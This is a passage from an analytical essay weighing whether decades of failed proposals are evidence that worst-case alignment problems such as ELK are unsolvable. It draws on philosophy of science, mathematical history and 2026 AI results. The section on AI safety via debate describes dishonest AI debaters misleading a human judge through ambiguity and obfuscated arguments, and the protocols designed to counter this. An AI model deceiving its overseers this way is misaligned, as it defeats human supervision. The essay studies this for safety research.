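The formula treats attempts as independent, but attempts by people who read the same papers seldom are. If the 30 failures in the example are equivalent to only 5 independent ones, the probabilities of the three hypotheses are about 23%, 38% and 39% instead of 2%, 45% and 53%, so "easy" remains plausible.

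We can drop the assumption of independence by replacing (1 − p)^n with a product of n factors. Each factor is the probability that one attempt fails, given that the problem is solvable and all the earlier attempts failed. A new idea with a real chance of working might contribute a factor of 0.9 or 0.95. An attempt that a known counterexample defeats unchanged contributes a factor of 1, so we can leave it out of the count. In the example, counting the 197 entries to ARC's contest separately gives 73% for "impossible", while counting only the 16 groups into which ARC sorted most of them gives 47%. The better figure is probably between the two, because entries in the same group differed in ways that could have mattered.

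Failures that all come from one family of methods have another limitation. Let g be the probability that the family contains a solution, if the problem is solvable at all. However many attempts from that family fail, the probability that the problem is solvable can't fall below

s(1 − g) / (s(1 − g) + 1 − s)

With s and g both at one half, the limit is one third. The failures can convince us that the family is hopeless, but they don't show whether some other family would work. A proof that the family is hopeless has the same effect as endlessly many failures within it, so Friedl and colleagues' theorem about training on behaviour, if it is correct and applies, takes a builder straight to this limit. How much that should worry the builder depends on how much hope there was for methods that look inside the model.

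The builder-breaker game can narrow the range of ideas people try. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* complained that players keep taking speculative dangers for granted until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter's example was a network that learns from a large body of recorded data and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. It might come to pursue diamonds, or to model its training process and pursue reward. Which happens depends on details of learning that researchers could investigate, but a breaker who says "it might model its training" can put the builder off a simple approach before anyone does.

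The essay's author replied that the builder is free to answer a counterexample with this kind of argument, and thought the complaint might point to a real bias, in which players treat counterexamples as conclusive and forget to return to abandoned approaches when others get stuck. If so, the later proposals all come from the approaches that earlier objections left over, and their failures overlap. Under the worst-case standard, though, the breaker's objection is valid if the bad outcome is possible. The exchange is therefore mostly about a different question, whether a method that fails in the worst case might still work in practice.

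### The No Alternatives Argument

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, the philosophers of science Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) study a more general version of this inference. They ask when failing to find an alternative to a theory counts as evidence for it. One of their examples is string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics whose distinctive effects are far beyond what present experiments can detect. Scientists sometimes trust such a theory because they have searched for a long time and found no other that meets the same requirements.

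Physicists' failure to find a rival to a theory can't support the theory directly, because the theory doesn't predict whether they will find one. Dawid and colleagues connect the failure to the theory through the number of rival theories that exist, which nobody knows. If there are few rivals, scientists are less likely to find one and more likely to have hit on the right theory already. So the failure to find a rival is evidence that rivals are few, which in turn is evidence for the theory.

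To make this precise, let T be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and let F be the fact that nobody has found an alternative. Y is the number of alternatives, and D is the difficulty of finding one, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what resources they have. The argument has five assumptions:

1. Once we know Y, learning F tells us nothing more about T.
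2. D and Y are independent.
3. At a given level of difficulty, more alternatives never make F more likely. For a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes F less likely.
4. More alternatives never make T more likely.
5. At least two values of Y are possible such that the smaller one makes T strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes F strictly more likely.

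These assumptions imply that P(T | F) > P(T). The proof expands P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) into a sum of terms. Each term takes two possible values of Y and multiplies the difference in the probability of T between them by the difference in the probability of F. By the third and fourth assumptions, these two differences never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. The fifth assumption makes at least one term positive. A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

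The argument also applies to the builder-breaker game if T is the claim that the problem is unsolvable and Y is the number of allowed proposals that work. T is then the claim that Y is zero, so anyone who knows Y knows whether T is true, and the first and fourth assumptions hold by definition. The fifth requires only that we start out unsure whether the problem is solvable, and that people would have had some chance of finding a solution if one existed.

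The second assumption looks doubtful here, because a problem with very few solutions is usually hard for that reason. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled out this assumption and proved a generalisation of the theorem. We don't need the assumption in the builder-breaker case. If the problem is unsolvable, F is certain, so observing F can't lower the probability that the problem is unsolvable.

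Dawid and colleagues also have to decide what counts as a separate theory, much as the breaker has to decide what counts as a separate failure. They count theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, as one theory. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s, physicists believed that no alternative to it could account for the data and expected to see evidence of it at the Large Hadron Collider, though they had no particular trust in any one detailed model of it. Failed proposals can similarly support a general claim. A builder who has tried many ways of training on human answers may become confident that no version of that approach will work, without having learned much about other methods.

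### How strong the argument is

The theorem gives only the direction of the change. Dawid and colleagues point out that failing to find an alternative to a theory also supports the claim that the problem is too hard for present-day scientists, perhaps more than it supports the theory. They measure support by the factor by which the evidence multiplies a claim's probability. For failed proposals, the factor for "unsolvable" is 1/P(F), the largest possible value. The factor for "too hard for us" can come arbitrarily close to that if the problem is hard enough. In the three-hypothesis example, thirty failures multiply the probability of "impossible" by 1.58 and that of "hard" by 1.36.

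Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the support may be too small to matter, since the formal argument can't guarantee more than a negligible amount. According to a reply by Dawid, Menon thinks the argument becomes significant only if one assigns implausible starting probabilities to the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that the required starting probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field. This defence is harder to use for worst-case alignment, which has no record of solved problems. Menon's objection therefore applies to failed proposals with some force, as the example with "very hard" showed.

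van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* objects to the fourth assumption. He sees no reason why a theory should become less probable because it has more rivals, since scientists don't choose theories at random. He argues that anyone who accepts the assumption has already accepted that something other than ordinary evidence can support a theory, so the proof begs the question.

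Van Basshuysen also gives a counterexample. Ten hypotheses are equally probable, and the first five depend on a background assumption. Evidence then rules out the first hypothesis, which makes the assumption less probable. He argues that a rational person may now lower the probability of the other four hypotheses that depend on it from 0.1 to about 0.099 each, even though each has one fewer rival. This seems to count the same evidence twice. Ruling out the first hypothesis already reduces the probability of the assumption from 5/10 to 4/9, and it leaves each of the nine remaining hypotheses at 1/9, which is more than 0.1. His broader point is sound, because it can matter which rivals disappear as well as how many. But neither version of the objection affects failed proposals. "Unsolvable" means that no proposal works, so nobody has to argue that the number of working proposals is relevant.

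Dawid's programme doesn't rest on this argument alone. According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), the argument is not significant confirmation by itself, because scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough to find the alternatives that exist. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid, quoted in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), hold that one needs at least two of three arguments together. The second argument is the track record of similar theories. If theories without known rivals have usually gone on to pass their tests, the next one probably will too. The third applies when a theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

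Both of these have counterparts for failed proposals. The track record corresponds to how often similar runs of failure in other fields ended in a proof of impossibility. Unexpected explanation corresponds to an account of why the known proposals fail that also correctly predicts how new ones will fail. An account that lets the breaker defeat a new proposal as soon as the builder describes it has much more support than one that only lists past failures.

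### Failing to find a proof

The Bayesian formula leaves out whether anyone has tried and failed to prove the problem impossible, which is also evidence. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) adapt the No Alternatives Argument to the search for arguments. If a claim is more probable when there are more good arguments for it, and a good argument is easier to find when there are more of them, then failing to find any counts against the claim.

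They also discuss the obvious difficulty that the same reasoning works against the opposite claim. Someone who notes the lack of good arguments for a claim but ignores the lack of good arguments against it has generally left out relevant evidence. They allow exceptions, such as when no independent argument is possible on one side. The philosopher N. R. Hanson thought the only case against green goblins is the lack of any reason to believe in them. Impossibility in computer science is different, because researchers can and often do prove that something can't be done.

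So the builder has to count failed attempts to prove the problem impossible as well as failed proposals. Let r be the chance that one serious attempt at an impossibility proof succeeds if the problem is impossible. After n failed proposals and m failed attempts at a proof, we multiply the weight of "impossible" by (1 − r)^m. In the three-hypothesis example with 30 failed proposals, suppose researchers have also made 10 independent attempts at a proof, each with a 5% chance of success if the problem is impossible. "Impossible" then falls from 53% to 40%, and "hard" rises from 45% to 57%. If nobody has looked for a proof, the lack of one is not evidence either way.

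In an extended version of his paper, Menon rejects the analogy between this argument and the No Alternatives Argument. But the calculation for failed proofs does not depend on the analogy, since it follows from Bayes' rule and a guess at r.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that, if no alignment method works in the worst case, someone can say something about why. He hadn't yet seen a good reason, and this made him a little more optimistic "for now". The argument is stronger the harder people have looked for a reason and the more likely they would be to recognise one. In 2021, researchers had spent at most a few years on the worst-case version of the problem, so the argument gave only weak evidence that the problem was solvable.

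### Evidence short of proof in mathematics

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya described patterns of reasoning about unproven conjectures. In one of them, a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true, especially if the consequence had seemed unlikely. If a problem is unsolvable, the next attempt to solve it will fail. Each failure therefore makes it more credible that the problem is unsolvable, and the failure of an attempt that had looked promising does so most. This is the main argument for counting failed attempts as evidence. Pólya thought that such patterns determine the direction in which our confidence should move, but that the size of the change can differ from person to person.

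Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have checked an enormous number of cases without finding an exception. The philosopher Alan Baker argues that these cases should not make us more confident in the conjecture, because every number checked is small compared with nearly all of those that remain, and small numbers may be unusual. Failed proposals are a biased sample too. People start with short, familiar ideas, and a solution, if there is one, may be neither short nor familiar. The overlap among the entries to ARC's contest suggests that this bias is real.

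Pólya's argument seems stronger here, with one qualification. Someone who agrees with Baker can still use Bayes' rule, but has to assign a small p to each attempt, because the ideas people try first are unlikely to include the solution. Each failure is then weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable, but it is still evidence unless the attempt had no chance of succeeding.

Christiano's standard for success depends on the same kind of evidence. He hopes at best for convincing arguments together with "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", and doesn't expect a proof that any alignment method is safe. Anyone who accepts years of failing to find a failure story as evidence that a method works can't consistently ignore years of failing to find a method. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the searchers were to find something if it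 existed.

### Published forecasts

Few people have put numbers on these questions. In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. A strategy with a flaw nobody had noticed would count, so the chance of finding one that works must be somewhat lower. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter.

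He attributed his optimism to "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and thought it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. One reason he gave was that the project had seemed much harder ten years earlier, when he would have given a much lower probability. His estimate rose over a decade in which every proposal failed in the worst case. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. The formula applies when all we learn from an attempt is that it failed, but he had also learned how to avoid some earlier difficulties, and he thought such progress more likely if the problem was solvable. One could object that researchers are poorly placed to judge their own progress, and he described much of his as rediscovering things other people already knew.

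Christiano put the odds for worst-case ELK at about even. In their ELK report, he and his colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to either solving the problem or knowing what makes it so difficult.

A simple calculation shows how a disappointing year might affect even odds. Suppose someone who thinks ELK has a 50% chance of being solvable also gives a 25% chance to major progress within a year, and believes that such progress can happen only if the problem is solvable. On a solvable problem, the chance of progress is then 50%. If the year passes without any, the probability that the problem is solvable becomes

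0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

One such year would then lower the estimated chance that the problem is solvable from 50% to 33%. This overstates the shift, because researchers can also make progress on an unsolvable problem. They might discover a clear hard case or a method that works in most situations, and ARC would have counted a clear account of the difficulty as progress. If the chance of progress is 35% on a solvable problem and 15% on an unsolvable one, the overall chance is still 25%, but a year without progress lowers the estimate only from 50% to 43%. If the chance is 25% either way, the estimate doesn't change. A disappointing year may also mean that the forecaster was too optimistic about the speed of research. In that case, the problem is more likely to be hard, whether or not it is solvable.

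The year ended without a solution to ELK, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem, which explains part of the difficulty, came only in 2026. Some later forecasts exist, but only from small prediction markets, where people bet on the answers to questions. In *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, traders at one point gave a 74% chance of "yes". The listed ways for the answer to be "no" are a practical solution to worst-case ELK, conclusive evidence that ELK is easy in practice or unnecessary, and a shift of effort to a much simpler subproblem. A proof that worst-case ELK is impossible isn't listed, so traders who thought the problem impossible and traders who thought it merely hard could both bet on "yes", and we can't tell from the price which they believed.

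A second market depends on whether Jacob Pfau will think, by the same date, that work on ELK has produced an important result. The price was 66% in an early copy of the market, when traders had staked very little, and 31% in a later one. So few people were betting that one or two of them could have caused the whole change.

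## Comparing the run with how other long runs of failure ended

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability that a problem is solvable, and nobody has a principled way to choose one for alignment. Earlier runs of failure offer some guidance. In each case below, people tried and failed for years or centuries, and we know how most of the cases ended.

| Problem | Run of failures | Ending |
|---|---|---|
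| Trisect any angle with compass and straightedge | 5th century BC to 1837 | Proof of impossibility |
| Solve every fifth-degree equation by radicals | 1545 to 1824 | Proof of impossibility |
| Compute on encrypted data | 1978 to 2009 | Solution |
| Make programs unreadable, in the strongest sense | 1976 to 2001 | Proof of impossibility |
| Make programs unreadable, in a weaker sense | 2001 to 2020 | Solution |
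| Find quickly whatever one can check quickly (P versus NP) | 1971 to now | Open |
| Supervise AI systems by having them debate | 2018 to now | Partial repair in 2025 |

### Trisecting the angle

Greek geometers could halve any angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but they never found a method for dividing every angle into three equal parts with the same tools. They succeeded with other tools, such as special curves or a ruler with two marks on it. In the fourth century AD, Pappus of Alexandria classed trisection among the problems that need curves such as parabolas. Amateurs kept sending in solutions, and in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining them, although it had no proof that they were all wrong.

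Pierre Wantzel published one in 1837. Each step with a compass and straightedge finds where lines and circles meet, which amounts to solving an equation of degree one or two. A chain of such steps, starting from a unit length, can therefore only produce lengths whose simplest equation with rational coefficients has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. To trisect an angle of 60°, one has to construct the length x = 2 cos 20°. The formula for the cosine of a tripled angle gives

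x³ − 3x − 1 = 0

A rational solution would have to be 1 or −1, and neither works, so the equation doesn't split into simpler ones and x has degree three. Three is not a power of two, so no construction produces x.

The new idea was to turn drawing into algebra. Geometers had been examining constructions one at a time, and Wantzel found a property that all constructions share, including those nobody had tried. There had been earlier signs that trisection was impossible. The tools that did trisect angles can also solve cubic equations, and in 1801 Gauss had stated, without publishing a proof, which regular polygons a compass and straightedge can't draw. His list includes the nine-sided polygon, and drawing it requires trisecting a 120° angle.

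### The quintic

Gerolamo Cardano's *Ars Magna* (1545) gave formulas for equations of degree three and four that use only arithmetic and taking roots. Mathematicians expected a similar formula for degree five, the quintic. For more than two centuries they tried to find one, mostly by looking for substitutions that would turn a quintic into an easier equation. Tschirnhaus, Euler and Bézout were among those who tried.

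In 1770–71 Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied why the earlier substitutions had worked instead of looking for another one. If an equation of degree four has solutions a, b, c and d, the expression ab + cd takes only three different values when the solutions are rearranged. It therefore satisfies an equation of degree three, which Cardano's formula can solve. The corresponding expression for five solutions takes six values, so it leads to an equation of degree six, one degree higher than the original. Lagrange thought it very doubtful that these methods would ever solve the quintic.

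In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a proof that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves the general fifth-degree equation, but the proof had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel gave a complete one in 1824. He showed that every root extracted in such a formula could be rewritten in terms of the equation's own solutions. The ways of swapping five solutions then allow one square root and, after that, no root that brings the formula closer to the solutions. Here too the proof needed a way to cover all formulas at once, and it came from studying the permutations of the solutions instead of the equations.

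Lagrange's analysis, half a century before Abel's proof, was the clearest warning. It explained why equations of degree two, three and four could be solved, and the same explanation predicted failure at degree five. As discussed in the previous section, an explanation like this counts for more than a list of failures.

### Computing on encrypted data

In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos asked whether one could process encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could then send encrypted records to an outside company, which would return an encrypted result without learning anything about the patients. A scheme that allows any computation on encrypted data is called fully homomorphic. Any computation breaks down into additions and multiplications, so a scheme only has to support unlimited numbers of both.

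Many schemes supported either addition or multiplication on encrypted data, but not both. Cryptanalysts broke several that were supposed to support both, including some of the original suggestions. In 1996 Boneh and Lipton showed, under a number-theoretic assumption, that a scheme supporting both is much easier to break than it should be if it always encrypts a given message the same way. In 2005 Boneh, Goh and Nissim published a scheme that allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication.

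Craig Gentry, then a graduate student at Stanford, built the first plausible full scheme in 2009. A simpler version, which he and three colleagues published the next year, shows the difficulty he had to get around. The secret key is an odd number p, and one encrypts a bit b as

c = pq + 2r + b

where q is a large random number and r is a small one. The term 2r + b is noise that hides the bit. The key's owner divides c by p, takes the remainder and checks whether it is odd. With p = 101, the numbers 714 (noise 7) and 510 (noise 5) are both encryptions of 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, as it should. Multiply by a third encryption of 1 with noise 3 and the noise becomes 105. That is larger than p, the remainder is 4, and the answer comes out as 0. Real schemes use enormous numbers, but the noise always overflows eventually.

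Gentry solved this by noticing that decryption is itself a computation, so one can carry it out on encrypted data. The owner publishes an encrypted copy of the key. When a ciphertext gets too noisy, anyone can run the decryption procedure on it using the encrypted key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, with noise that depends only on the length of the decryption procedure. Once Gentry had simplified decryption enough to fit within the noise limit, computations could go on indefinitely.

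A sceptic in 2008 could have cited thirty years of failure to build fully homomorphic encryption, along with a partial impossibility result by Boneh and Lipton. But that result covered only schemes without randomness, and Gentry's scheme uses random noise. The 2005 scheme was better evidence of whether the problem could be solved, since it did everything required except multiply encrypted values more than once.

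### Making programs unreadable

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman, the founders of public-key cryptography, suggested that one might create a public-key system by making a program unintelligible while keeping it working, which is now called program obfuscation. For a long time, programmers obfuscated code with informal tricks that others learned to undo.

Barak, Goldreich, Impagliazzo and four colleagues gave exact definitions of obfuscation in 2001 and proved that the strongest is unattainable. It requires that the scrambled code reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running the program on chosen inputs. Suppose a program C contains two long random strings, α and β, and outputs β when its input is α and 0 otherwise. A second program, D, takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only feed inputs to C and D will never guess α, so they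 can't tell C from a program that always outputs 0. But anyone with working code for C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1. The full proof combines C and D in a single program. In the builder-breaker game, this construction would be a counterexample to every obfuscator.

The same paper defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody should be able to tell which one a given scrambled version came from. The counterexample doesn't apply, because C and the always-zero program behave differently. It wasn't obvious that the weaker goal was useful, and twelve years passed before Garg, Gentry and four colleagues published a candidate in 2013. The candidate relied on multilinear maps, a new and poorly understood tool. Attackers soon found weaknesses in every known version of the tool and broke several obfuscators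 built from it.

Researchers responded by reducing the degree of the multilinear maps that obfuscators needed. The degree is roughly the number of encrypted values one can multiply together. The first obfuscators needed a degree that grew with the program, but by 2017 researchers had reduced it to five and then three. They aimed for degree two because cryptographers had used maps of that degree for years and trusted them. Jain, Lin and Sahai reached it in 2020 with a construction whose security follows from four assumptions that specialists had already studied.

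The falling degree was a visible sign of progress, even while every complete candidate looked shaky. By the previous section's reasoning about failed proofs, the lack of an impossibility proof was almost no evidence that indistinguishability obfuscation was possible, because nobody had a realistic chance of finding one. If P equalled NP, indistinguishability obfuscation would be easy, so proving it impossible would have required proving P ≠ NP.

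The solutions for homomorphic encryption and obfuscation both rely on assumptions that nobody has proved. Cryptographers' trust in these assumptions also comes from a run of failures, because capable people have tried for years to break them without success.

### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class whose "yes" answers come with a proof that a computer can check that quickly. Stephen Cook asked in 1971 whether the two are the same. Since then, researchers have found thousands of NP-complete problems, which are so closely related that a fast algorithm for any one of them would solve every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, nor a proof that none exists. (Researchers do know why several standard proof techniques can't settle the question.)

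William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P = NP. The share who thought P ≠ NP was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the 2019 respondents who had thought hard about the question, it was 99%. Much of the increase came from a fall in the share who gave no opinion, since the share who expected P = NP stayed at about one in ten. The respondents volunteered, and many had read the same textbooks, so their answers aren't anything like a hundred independent judgements.

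Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, set out the case for the majority view in a 2014 essay, *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. People in many fields wanted fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, often before anyone knew that the problems were related, and a success in any field would have given fast algorithms for all of them. He adds a stronger argument about approximate answers. In Max-3SAT, for example, the goal is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. A fast algorithm always satisfies at least 7/8 of the best possible number, and guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. Many other problems show a similar match, with the known algorithms stopping exactly where the hardness proofs begin. If P = NP, thresholds like 7/8 would have no special significance, and each of these matches would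 be a coincidence.

The dissenters accept that the search for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem has failed so far. Richard Lipton, a computer scientist who has long asked colleagues to keep an open mind, points to the field's poor record of guessing what computers can't do. In 1960 Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, and a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster method within days. Few people now look seriously for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, so more recent failures are weaker evidence that none exists. Donald Knuth thinks that P = NP, but that the proof won't provide a usable algorithm. There are so many possible algorithms with running time n^M, for some enormous M, that he finds it hard to believe they all fail.

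Knuth's argument is a useful check on the majority's because nobody has searched among algorithms of that kind. But it doesn't explain the matches between algorithms and hardness proofs, so the majority's case, which is more than a count of failures, seems stronger.

### Two confident guesses from 2026

Complexity theorists made a bolder guess about the same failures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every condition on such a list. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated around 1999, holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Hundreds of papers relied on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI systems had refuted it.

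The claimed algorithm is faster than any exponential but slower than any polynomial, so it doesn't settle P versus NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and that this version confirms a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organise an outside review, which had not finished when the article appeared. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated. He had some grounds for doubt, since the best known algorithms for 3-SAT took about 1.334^n steps in 1999 and 1.308^n in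 2011, and no one had shown that the base had to stop falling.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the refutation of ETH had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Since ETH is certainly false if P = NP, Bayes' rule implies that this drop fits someone who already thought ETH had about a 59% chance of being false even if P ≠ NP. Someone who started at 97% but gave ETH a 90% chance of being true if P ≠ NP should have dropped to 76%. The details of the algorithm might justify a smaller drop, for example if we can see from them why the method can't reach polynomial time. Without such a reason, anyone who was very sure of ETH because attempts to find faster algorithms had failed should now be noticeably less sure of P ≠ NP.

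Aaronson then went back up to 96% after OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations made of additions and multiplications. Anthropic posted its proof with documentation saying that no human mathematician had checked it, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

The other guess was optimistic. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent could be reduced to 2, and that he knew of no strong argument for it. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. If the proof holds up,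 most of the field was wrong about how far decades of steady improvement could go.

So the field seems to have been wrong about both a method it thought impossible and a goal it thought reachable. Neither guess had anything like the matching results that support P ≠ NP.

### Supervising AI by debate

Alignment has its own run of failures, which looks a lot like ARC's work on ELK. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a person could judge questions far beyond their own ability. In theory, if both sides argued perfectly, a judge who can only check simple steps could reach correct verdicts on a very large class of problems.

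The failures came when researchers at OpenAI tried debates between people. Dishonest debaters escaped by using words ambiguously and later changing what they meant. The researchers added a form of cross-examination, in which one side could question a copy of its opponent that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a worse difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem.

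Suppose N is a number with thousands of digits and is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can quickly tell that N isn't prime, because there are fast tests for that, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors, up to the square root of N, into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one. The judge can't just trust its word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. The honest debater could use the fast test here instead, but many questions may have no such alternative.

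In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave a debate protocol in which the honest side needs only a modest amount of computing if it can carry out the reasoning it is defending. The protocol didn't deal with arguments whose flaw nobody can find. In 2025 the same three proposed another protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on the disputed claims.

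In the example, an honest estimator would give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. The expected number of false claims is then one, so the estimates don't support the conclusion that N is prime. The dishonest prover has to show that some estimates are wrong. But it doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't do better than the estimator and faces the same hard problem it had tried to give its opponent.

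The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The argument about ranges is far from stable, because moving each estimate from 99.9% to 100% turns "not prime" into "prime". An honest prover with a number that really is prime would therefore lose if this were its only argument, so it has to find a stable one. The protocol also assumes that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, that people judge the simplest claims correctly, and that training produces AIs that play well.

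A breaker who accepts the rest would now need to find a true claim that matters and has no stable argument, which is a much more specific task than in 2020. Whether many such claims exist is an open question. By the signs in the section on sorting counterexamples, the run on debate is making progress, but that progress came from adding an assumption about the world, and the work has not shown that the worst case satisfies it.

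### What automated search adds

Until recently, all the attempts in these runs came from people, who are few and work slowly. AI systems now attempt open problems in bulk, and the usual test is the set of problems that Paul Erdős left unsolved. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts at these problems showed a success rate of one to two percent, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). In May, The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* reported that a DeepMind system had solved 9 out of 353.

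A better-controlled test followed in September. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems, all open in August, that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five solved problems, at a cost of more than $220,000.

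Astra's results on individual problems bear on whether repeated attempts are independent. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems, including all six attempts at one of them, and failed in all 172 attempts at the rest. If every attempt at every problem had had the same 7% chance of success, the chance of six successes in six attempts at a given problem would have been about one in seven million. The problems clearly differ a great deal in difficulty for Astra, so a tenth failure on a problem after nine others adds little evidence. But Astra solved two of the five problems only once in three attempts each, so one or two failures aren't much evidence either.

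The failures turned out to be even weaker evidence about other systems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty, had been solved by 29 October, in about two months. Astra had failed to solve twelve of these in the earlier attempts. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs. One disproved a conjecture from the early 1930s about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. People who had spent decades trying to prove it could not have succeeded, but their failures looked no different from failures on the three conjectures that were true.

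Two things limit what this means for a problem like ELK. First, an automated search needs an exact statement, so it would have to start from definitions like Friedl and colleagues' and look for proofs or refutations of precise variants. Second, a correct answer may not explain anything. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had so far learned little from it. A similar proof that ELK is unsolvable would answer the question without giving Christiano the explanation he hoped for.

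### Selection bias

Of the five runs in the table that have ended, three ended in a proof of impossibility and two in a solution. This does not justify a starting probability of 40% for a solution, because people remember these cases for their dramatic endings, and choosing other cases would change the ratio. Adding the other two classical Greek problems, squaring the circle and doubling the cube, gives five impossibilities out of seven. Such lists also rarely include runs that people abandoned without an answer.

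Reports about AI have the same bias. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough, in 372 groups. If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but some results are only partial and outsiders have not verified many of them. Epoch AI's test avoids most of this bias because it fixed the list in advance and counted every failure. Its sample is still unusual because it contains only problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, and the 17 that were solved are the ones that took the least time.

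After a problem is solved, the earlier attempts can also seem to have made less progress than they did. OpenAI's first press release on a set of results from August 2026 said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported experts' objections that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and OpenAI changed the wording. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved, though he said so after it had been.

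Hindsight can also make partial success look like a better sign of a coming solution than it is. Partial success came before Gentry's scheme and before obfuscation, but mathematicians in 1600 also had formulas for degrees two, three and four, which must have looked like excellent progress towards degree five. Matrix multiplication algorithms improved for decades but, if OpenAI's proof is right, were never going to bring the exponent down to 2. The quintic was different because Lagrange explained the partial successes, and his explanation also showed why they would stop. The techniques that made ARC hopeful about ELK in 2021 were partial successes without such an explanation, so they are consistent with ELK being either solvable or unsolvable.

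## Proving that no proposal in a class can work

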